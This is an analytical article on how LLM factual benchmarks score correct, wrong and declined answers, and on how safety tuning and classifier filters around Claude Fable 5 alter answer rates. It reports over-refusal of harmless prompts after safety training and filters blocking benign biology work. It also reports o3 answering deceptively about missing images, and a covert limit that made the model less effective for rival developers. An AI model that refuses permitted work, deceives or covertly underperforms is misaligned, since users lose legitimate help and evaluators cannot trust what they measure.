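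The two smallest GPT-5 models declined more than half of the questions, while the larger ones declined at most 7%. Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a small model to detect its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in that language, whereas one with a little ability has to estimate its confidence in each answer. But size can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini is also small and declined almost no questions. OpenAI must have changed something in training between o4-mini and its successor, though the card does not identify the change.

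Declining more questions did not make every small model reliable. The nano model declined 58% of the questions and was still wrong on about three quarters of those it answered, hardly better than o4-mini. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined slightly fewer than nano and was right almost twice as often when it answered.

The card also describes how OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. In a related test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. On AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable or badly specified questions, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should abstain, and o3 recognised 44%. Yet gpt-5-thinking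 still declined only 5% of SimpleQA questions, which suggests that a model can learn to recognise that an image is missing without learning to recognise that it doesn't know a fact.

These counts go out of date even when a model keeps its name. When Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1.0%. In the August 2025 system card, which OpenAI says uses the latest versions of models still in service, GPT-4o answered 44% correctly and declined about 4%.

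Anthropic has similarly counted correct, wrong and unsure answers on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27.0% were wrong, so it was right on 69% of the questions it answered. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

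### How AA-Omniscience works

Comparing models from different companies requires giving them the same test with the same instructions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, built at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

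A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from recognised publications and then revised or dropped the unsuitable ones. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract-law case by adding the court and the year. It dropped one that asked when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer was a fact about the source, not the subject. Each remaining question has a single short answer, such as a name, date or number. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

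The models answer without web search or documents. The prompt instructs them to give just the answer, but to make it clear if they don't know or need more context or tools, because that is better than a wrong answer. Unlike the prompts that Kalai and colleagues propose, it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than declining.

Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers in the original study. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. It gives each answer one of four grades. For a question asking for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply stating that the tested model would need to check a reliable source counts as not attempted.

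### Net score and hallucination rate

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted answers. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is

$$\text{net} = 100\cdot\frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, and partial answers and declined questions count as zero. A model therefore scores best by answering only when it has more than a 50% chance of being correct.

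The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include declined and partial answers. Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate can differ greatly from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions, show the difference.

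| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 8% |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 50% |

Most users would trust Model A's answers more, even though its hallucination rate is much higher. The rate is high because the model almost never declines the few questions it can't answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy on the test, at 57%, with a hallucination rate of 86%. As newsletter writer karozieminski explained, the hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, and partially answered or declined about 6%.

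The definition in OpenAI's SimpleQA table gives much lower hallucination rates for the same responses. o3's rate in that table is 46%, but it would be 100% by Artificial Analysis's formula, because o3 never declined to answer, so every response that wasn't correct was wrong. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures are 40% and 89%. Hallucination rates from two publishers need to be converted to the same definition before they are compared.

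Adding or removing questions that a model gets right doesn't change Artificial Analysis's version of the hallucination rate, so it depends less than accuracy does on how many easy questions a test contains. But a model can also lower this rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, and a model that declined everything would have a perfect rate of zero. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it began to decline 20 of the questions it had been getting right, the rate would fall to 22/52, or 42%, although it would make exactly as many errors as before. Its net score would fall from 46 to 26.

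### From the 2025 launch to version 1.1

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models at the launch in November 2025, and only three had a net score above zero. The other 33 would have done at least as well by never answering. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 got more questions right.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which leaves out the questions that models had come to answer too easily. As of 1 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46), according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy.

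The company's headline figures rarely include all three shares, but any two of its measures determine the rest, apart from how to divide the remainder between partial and declined answers. Writing the net score *n* and the hallucination rate *h* as fractions, the share of right answers is

$$\frac{n + h}{1 + h}$$

For Gemini 4 Carbon, *n* is 0.54 and *h* is 0.11, which gives 58.6%. Rounding in the published figures could change this result by less than one percentage point. In the table, the published figures are in bold, and the others are calculated from them.

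| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | **36%** | 31% | 33% | 49% | **4.8** |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | **39%** | 39% | 22% | **64%** | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | **39%** | 49% | 12% | **81%** | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | **16%** | 22% | 62% | **26%** | −6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | **11%** | **54** |
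| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | **68%** | 22% | 10% | 69% | **46** |

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Excluding partial answers, 93% of Carbon's answers were correct, compared with 76% of Fable's. Fable's hallucination rate is higher than Grok 4's was in 2025, but a much smaller share of Fable's answers is wrong.

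Which of the two is better depends on the cost of an error. The next table applies different penalties to the same counts.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Jackson and colleagues considered a penalty of half a point for a future version, partly because a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 at the launch. With that penalty, the two models would be almost level, and the published figures are too rounded to show which would be ahead. The comparison at stricter penalties is a little unfair to Fable, which might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the penalty for an error.

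The headline figures omit the full counts for two models, but the published rankings also put limits on those counts. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It was not among the top three for net score, so its net score was at most 46, which by the formula means at most about 48% of its answers were right. At least half of its responses must have been partial or declined. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 at maximum effort. Its accuracy at that setting was at most 66%, the third-highest figure on the accuracy list, so it answered at most about 18% of the questions wrong, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1.

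Larger models don't reliably decline more of the questions they can't answer correctly. Among the models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

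### Anthropic's own run

Anthropic uses the public part of AA-Omniscience in its reports. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. Anthropic graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, with no separate grade for partial answers. Its description of the test does not quote the instruction about declining.

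The 57 is well above the 46 that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5.1, and the change of version may be enough to explain the gap. If a fifth of the old questions were ones the model always got right, removing them would reduce the net total from 57 points on 100 questions to 37 on 80, which is 46 per hundred. Other differences could contribute, including the grader, the prompt and Fable's stricter safety filters, which can pass a question to a less capable model.

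The choice of public questions is a less likely cause. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, so that developers cannot train on them, and compares scores on the public and private questions. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the two scores had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. However, the original public set had only 600 questions, which gives a score like Mythos 5.1's a standard error of two to three points.

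Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. If the two models had the same knowledge, this would mean that Mythos 5.1 got about half of the additional questions it answered right. The threshold rule predicts this near the best possible net score, where answering one more question barely changes the score on average. Two models can therefore have the same net score and quite different answer rates.

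### What declining costs

The increase in declined answers is clearer between two Google models. On the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. If both models got about half of all questions right, about 19 questions in every hundred went from wrong to declined or partial, and the net score rose by about 19 points.

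The simplest explanation is that the newer model declined mostly questions that the older one had been getting wrong, so the extra caution lost almost no correct answers. But accuracy would also stay the same if Gemini 3.1 Pro knew the answers to five more questions in every hundred and declined five that it would have got right. To measure that loss directly, a tester would have to make the model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right.

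OpenAI's two small models differ in much the same way. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, but the drop in wrong answers was about 25 times the drop in right ones. Between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, it was only about twice as large. A model that guesses at almost everything, as o4-mini did, can decline more often and lose few right answers, because most of its guesses are wrong. Declining more should lose a larger share of right answers for Fable 5.1, which is at the top of the current ranking and already gets three quarters of its answers right. Each pair compares different models, so the ratios give only a rough idea of how many right answers a single model would lose by declining more.

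### One point on the curve

A set of counts gives only one point on a model's risk-coverage curve. Suppose Fable 5.1 declined another 27 questions in every hundred, to match Carbon's answer rate of 63%. If those 27 included all 22 that it now gets wrong, its accuracy on the questions it still answered would be 100%. If it now gets all 27 right, that accuracy would fall to 65%. The published counts are compatible with any accuracy from 65% to 100%, so readers cannot tell from them which model is better at ranking its own answers.

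The counts are even less informative about whether a model's confidence is calibrated. Carbon was right on 93% of the questions it answered, but the counts don't include its confidence in those answers. Carbon may also have declined questions on which it had a 60% chance of being right. That would have lowered its net score, since answering ten such questions gains two points on average.

A model with a negative net score is wrong more often than right when it answers, so at least some of its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, and it would have scored higher by declining them. Either it overestimated the chance that those answers were right, or it assigned them a low probability and gave them anyway. The counts alone don't show which happened, but the second is quite possible, given how poorly the models in Moon's tests followed a stated threshold.

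Jackson and colleagues' selection of questions makes models look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, and 80 of them are right. If the test's designers then discard half of the questions it got right because they are too easy, 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones remain, so the model's accuracy falls to 67% while its confidence stays at 80%. The effect is strongest for the models that the designers used to filter the questions, but it extends to others that know the same facts. Removing the saturated questions in version 1.1 also makes models look more overconfident. A hard test can show which models decline more sensibly, but it exaggerates how often they would be wrong on ordinary questions.

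### Prompts and grading

The instruction about declining can change the counts as much as the choice of model does. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small study of older OpenAI models. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all 100 questions taken from TruthfulQA and asked without supporting text, while GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. The researchers counted these abstentions as correct because the prompts contained no evidence for an answer. In their main test, which also had answerable questions, the same instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini needlessly decline 10% of the answerable ones.

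Grading adds uncertainty because a small difference in wording can move an answer from one category to another. Under the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is "28" million dollars, because it is too detailed, yet "100.2 million" is fully correct when the reference is "100 million". NumPy version "1.5" is graded incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", although the accompanying explanation describes the answer as correct but incomplete. Each step down, from correct to partially correct or from partially correct to incorrect, lowers the score by one point before scaling.

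A model can also mention the right answer without getting credit or risking a penalty. In one grading example, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the response is graded "not attempted". Models that often hedge like this will have a lower hallucination rate than models that make the same guess plainly.

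Partially correct answers can make up a noticeable part of the remainder. Jackson and colleagues report that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to only about 38%, so it must have given partially correct answers to at least about 3% of the questions, even allowing for rounding. If Gemini 4 Carbon gave a similar number of partially correct answers, it declined about 34% of the questions rather than 37%.

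Reference answers can be incomplete. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a program requiring an exact match may mark a valid answer wrong because it is missing from the list. A grading model can recognise many alternative wordings, but it cannot be relied on to accept a different correct answer that is not in the reference.

AA-Omniscience, like SimpleQA, does not separate refusals from admissions of ignorance. A drop in the answer rate on its health questions could therefore come from greater caution about uncertain facts or from stricter rules about medical and biological topics.

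## How safety training and safety filters lower the answer rate

Declining the questions a model is least sure of raises its accuracy when answering, as in the 100-question example, but declining by topic may not. The difference depends on how many of the declined questions the model would have got right. Let *a* be the share of questions the model would get right if it answered everything, *d* the share it declines, and *m* the share of the declined questions it would have got right. Then

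$$\text{accuracy when answering} = \frac{a - d\,m}{1-d} = a + \frac{d}{1-d}\,(a - m)$$

Accuracy when answering therefore rises only if *m* is lower than *a*. When a model refuses by topic, *m* depends on how accurate the model is on that topic, so refusing questions on a topic where it is especially accurate lowers both accuracy figures. The benefit of such refusals is the harm they prevent, which neither figure measures.

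### Safety data and harmless prompts

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how the amount of safety data changes a model. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and two other open models on each mixture. Each safety example paired a hostile prompt from an Anthropic collection with a response written by an OpenAI model, and most of the responses were refusals.

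Without the safety examples, 44 of 50 hand-checked LLaMA-7B responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000, which is 2% to 5% of the training mixture. Scores on standard tests hardly changed. Adding 2,000 safety examples lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

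The same 2,000 examples made the model overcautious in more than half of its responses to 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The standard tests could not detect this because they usually give the model no way to decline. Their stable scores suggest that the safety data did not erase knowledge, but they don't measure the answer rate.

Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. This suggests that the models had partly learned to respond to the form of a request rather than its meaning.

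Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part of a refusal causes this. They split each safety response into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They then fine-tuned the base versions of four open models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety responses. The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct and with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from XSTest, which also supplied Bianchi and colleagues' 50 prompts.

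| Safety responses in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 2% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Statement only | 2% | 48% | 1% | 56% |
| Reason only | 6% | 71% | 6% | 75% |
| Reason that names the request | 5% | 80% | 8% | 83% |

Leaving out the statement raised compliance with harmless prompts by 26 to 32 percentage points, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests on this set by four to six points. On four collections of harder prompts, many of them designed to get around safety training, the reason-only models complied slightly less often on average than those trained on full refusals.

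Much of the drop in compliance came from repeating the same opening. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal before every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama still complied with only 44% of the XSTest prompts, close to the 39% with full refusals. Using 15 different refusal statements raised compliance from 39% to 55%.

In another experiment, they added the statement only to training responses whose prompts contained a particular word. Adding it for "shoot" cut compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%. The effect sometimes extended to prompts containing other words. Compliance with harmless "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when the statement accompanied "money", and to 42% when it accompanied any of the other four words.

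These models refused prompts that contained certain words, which is a cruder rule than refusing by topic. The presence of the word "shoot" in a prompt has little to do with whether the model can answer it correctly, so such refusals should remove right and wrong answers alike.

### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used in GPT-5 to try to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. In the paper's main example, a user asks for technical figures for igniting fireworks from a distance. The older model o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, gave the figures when the question sounded neutral and refused when the wording was more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the figures but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for vendors.

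During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the helpfulness *h* of a response from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety *s* on the same scale. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to a risky question is very helpful but mostly unsafe (*h* = 1, *s* = 0.2), a bare refusal is safe but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1), and general guidance is safe and fairly useful (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1). The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. With β = 0.2, the formula for the optimum of reward training multiplies the odds of general guidance over a bare refusal by *e*<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12.

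To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, the safe responses of the version trained with the new method scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. This version was safer than the other on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on malicious prompts overall, but slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

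Human reviewers compared the two versions' responses to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, against 87% of the other version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Safe completions make the answer rate harder to define. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice without direct help scores 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative scores 3, and a full answer scores 4. A factual benchmark would probably count GPT-5's reply about fireworks as not attempted, because it contains none of the requested figures. The method can therefore make a response much more useful without raising the answer rate on questions that need a specific fact.

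*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on training models to explain their refusals and offer safer alternatives. If test designers keep counting all declined questions in a single category, they will miss this improvement.

### The missing calibration experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the safety data and measured expected calibration error (ECE). Bianchi et al. and OpenAI both trained suitable models, but neither reported how well calibrated the models were.

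Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token of each response to harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. Entropy was lower after training with refusal statements than after training with reasons alone, so the model's first-token probabilities were more concentrated. This reflects greater certainty about whether to refuse, which need not affect the model's confidence in factual answers.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) measured ECE after fine-tuning on general instruction data rather than safety data. It links the loss of calibration to earlier findings that fine-tuning makes a network's internal representations of different prompts less diverse. If that is the cause, training on hundreds of near-identical refusals might harm calibration more than training on the same number of varied answers, but this is a conjecture.

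Bianchi and colleagues' design would need only small changes to isolate the effect of safety data on calibration. Researchers could measure ECE on harmless factual questions at each amount of safety data and compare the results with those of models trained on the same number of extra ordinary examples.

### Filters around Claude Fable 5

A developer can also place a filter around a finished model. The filter lowers the answer rate without changing the model's weights, so it cannot affect the calibration of the model's token probabilities. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with both safety training and filters. In a later post about the model, Anthropic distinguishes training the model to decline dangerous requests from using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for misuse during a conversation.

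According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on Fable's output. When they flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Developers using the API received a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters removed, was available only to selected partners.

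Independent testers had to decide how to score the flagged tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) used Opus 4.8 as a fallback to answer them and published one blended score. The fallback was used on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, mostly on science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company also used the fallback because Fable 5 refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity.

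*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, adds that Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The article also covers Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks co-led by a research centre at UC Berkeley. The test's evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and they separated the tasks it completed alone from those Opus 4.8 helped with.

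In the table, the published scores are in bold and the others are calculated from them.

| Test | Fallback answers included | Flagged tasks counted as failures | Flagged tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (Vals AI) | **93.18%** | **55.56%** | 89–100% |
| Vals Index (Vals AI) | **75.14%** | **74.92%** | not known |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | **53%** | 44–53% | 48–58% |
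| Agents' Last Exam | **22.0%** | 15–19% | **22.8%** |

On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions, so the filter must have flagged at least that many. Fable 5 answered 55.6% of the questions correctly, so the filter flagged at most 44.4%. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered, but the refusals moved it from second place to 94th in overall accuracy.

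The Vals Index barely moved, presumably because its tests include few tasks on the filtered topics.

The figures for Agents' Last Exam are slightly inconsistent. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on the diverted ones. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the combined rate would be 21.0%, not the published 22.0%. The published rates imply that about 15% of the tasks were diverted, and the article does not explain the difference.

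The software company Tessl left out refused tasks when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. Counting those refusals as zero would lower Fable 5's score to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would be ahead if it did about as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest.

### Why answered and diverted tasks are not comparable

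The filter diverts tasks by topic, so the tasks left for the main model have a different mix of topics from the full test. Suppose a test has 50 biology and 50 law questions, and the main model would get 45 of the biology questions and 30 of the law questions right. The filter diverts 40 of the biology questions to a weaker model, which gets 32 of them right. The main model answers the other 60 questions and gets 39 right.

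| What the score describes | Score |
|---|---|
| The main model without a filter | 75% |
| Both models together | 71% |
| The main model on the questions it answered | 65% |
| The main model with diverted questions counted as failures | 39% |
| The weaker model on the diverted questions | 80% |

The weaker model's 80% is higher than the main model's 65% only because the biology questions were easier for both. The main model would have got 36 of the 40 diverted questions right, or 90%.

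Results for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, allow a similar comparison with real data. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with and without the tasks on which a fallback model helped. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so readers can separate the two groups.

| Test | Passed without a fallback | Passed with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
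| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |

The official SRE Bench score was 22.9% with the fallback answers and 10.7% without them. Fable 5.1 passed 42% of the tasks it completed alone, but it might not have passed 42% of the other 195. Those tasks may have been harder, and the fallback model may also have been weaker.

To separate these explanations, testers need results from both models on the same tasks. Agents' Last Exam provides these for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Getting results for the diverted tasks would require running Fable's underlying model on them without the filter, which outside testers could not do.

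A filter that checks every step is also more likely to stop long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of triggering the filter, a five-step task has a 5% chance of triggering it, while a 50-step task has a 39% chance. Long tasks are often harder, so the filter can remove difficult tasks even if it doesn't measure difficulty. This may be one reason for the high refusal rate on Agents' Last Exam.

After a single flag, the API may also send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. When the coding-tool company Kilo tested Fable 5, Opus handled 861 of 5,408 steps, including every step in 53 sessions. Kilo notes that this rate was higher than in ordinary use because its tasks resembled the kind of debugging that tends to trigger the filter.

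### The case for the filters and the objections

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) uses captopril as an example of work whose purpose is hard to judge. Scientists developed this blood-pressure drug by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a request for help with such work can look the same whether the user is developing a drug or a weapon. Anthropic therefore added a "safety margin" and blocked many requests that were very likely harmless, because it considered missing a dangerous request much worse than blocking a harmless one.

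Anthropic acknowledged launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else. It also preferred redirecting blocked queries to another capable model over refusing them, since users would still get an answer. At launch, Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some tests showed much higher rates, which is compatible with that average because academic benchmarks contain far more advanced science than most conversations do.

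Testers objected that they could not always tell which model they were measuring. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a separate log entry recorded any switch to another model, but the answer did not mention it. Kilo argued that a refusal is easier to notice than a fallback, which lets a task finish with plausible output from a different model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required 30-day storage of all prompts and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

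*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concluded that the filters had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That conclusion is fair for biology and cybersecurity, but too strong for the Vals Index, where the two scores differ by 0.22 percentage points. The article also concedes that a score without the filters would be for a model the public could not use.

Anthropic's original protection against helping rival AI developers was harder to detect. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model would still respond to these developers but would be less effective at developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden limit like this lowers accuracy without lowering the answer rate, so a tester would mistake it for a lack of ability.

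Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over a hidden limit on the model's capabilities. Anthropic then replaced the limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

### Changes after the launch

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July after suspending it. According to Mercor, which tests models on professional work, the model returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5's score on Mercor's software engineering test fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, while its results on other professional tasks hardly changed. A benchmark score can therefore fall even when the developer changes only the filter.

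On 7 August, Anthropic reported that an update narrowing the biology filters had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then handle most everyday health questions and more clinical work, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It said this addressed a major complaint from developers, some of whom wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. The new filter let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked requests to write exploits.

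Anthropic explains in its system card that it kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The model's filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1. The 8% figure for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, so fallbacks did not necessarily halve. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, but because the scoring is blended, that figure may include questions that another model answered.

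Biologists still got many refusals. The biology software company LatchBio found Fable 5.1's analyses more rigorous than those of Opus 5, but the filters blocked harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun the analysis. In the median case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. A tester who counts such a task as declined discards work that may have been correct.

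Testers can now identify filter refusals more easily. Anthropic's current documentation, which covers Fable 5.1 and several smaller models, describes a label that marks each classifier refusal and usually gives the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records this label, which lets testers count these refusals separately from replies of "I don't know". The label does not cover refusals that the model writes because of its safety training, so graders still have to identify those from the text.

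One labelled category depends on the prompt's format rather than its topic. The filter can refuse a request for the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, for example in a "scratchpad" field, and Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category. Researchers often use such prompts to study how a model reaches its answers, so a test's wording can lower the answer rate even when every question is harmless.
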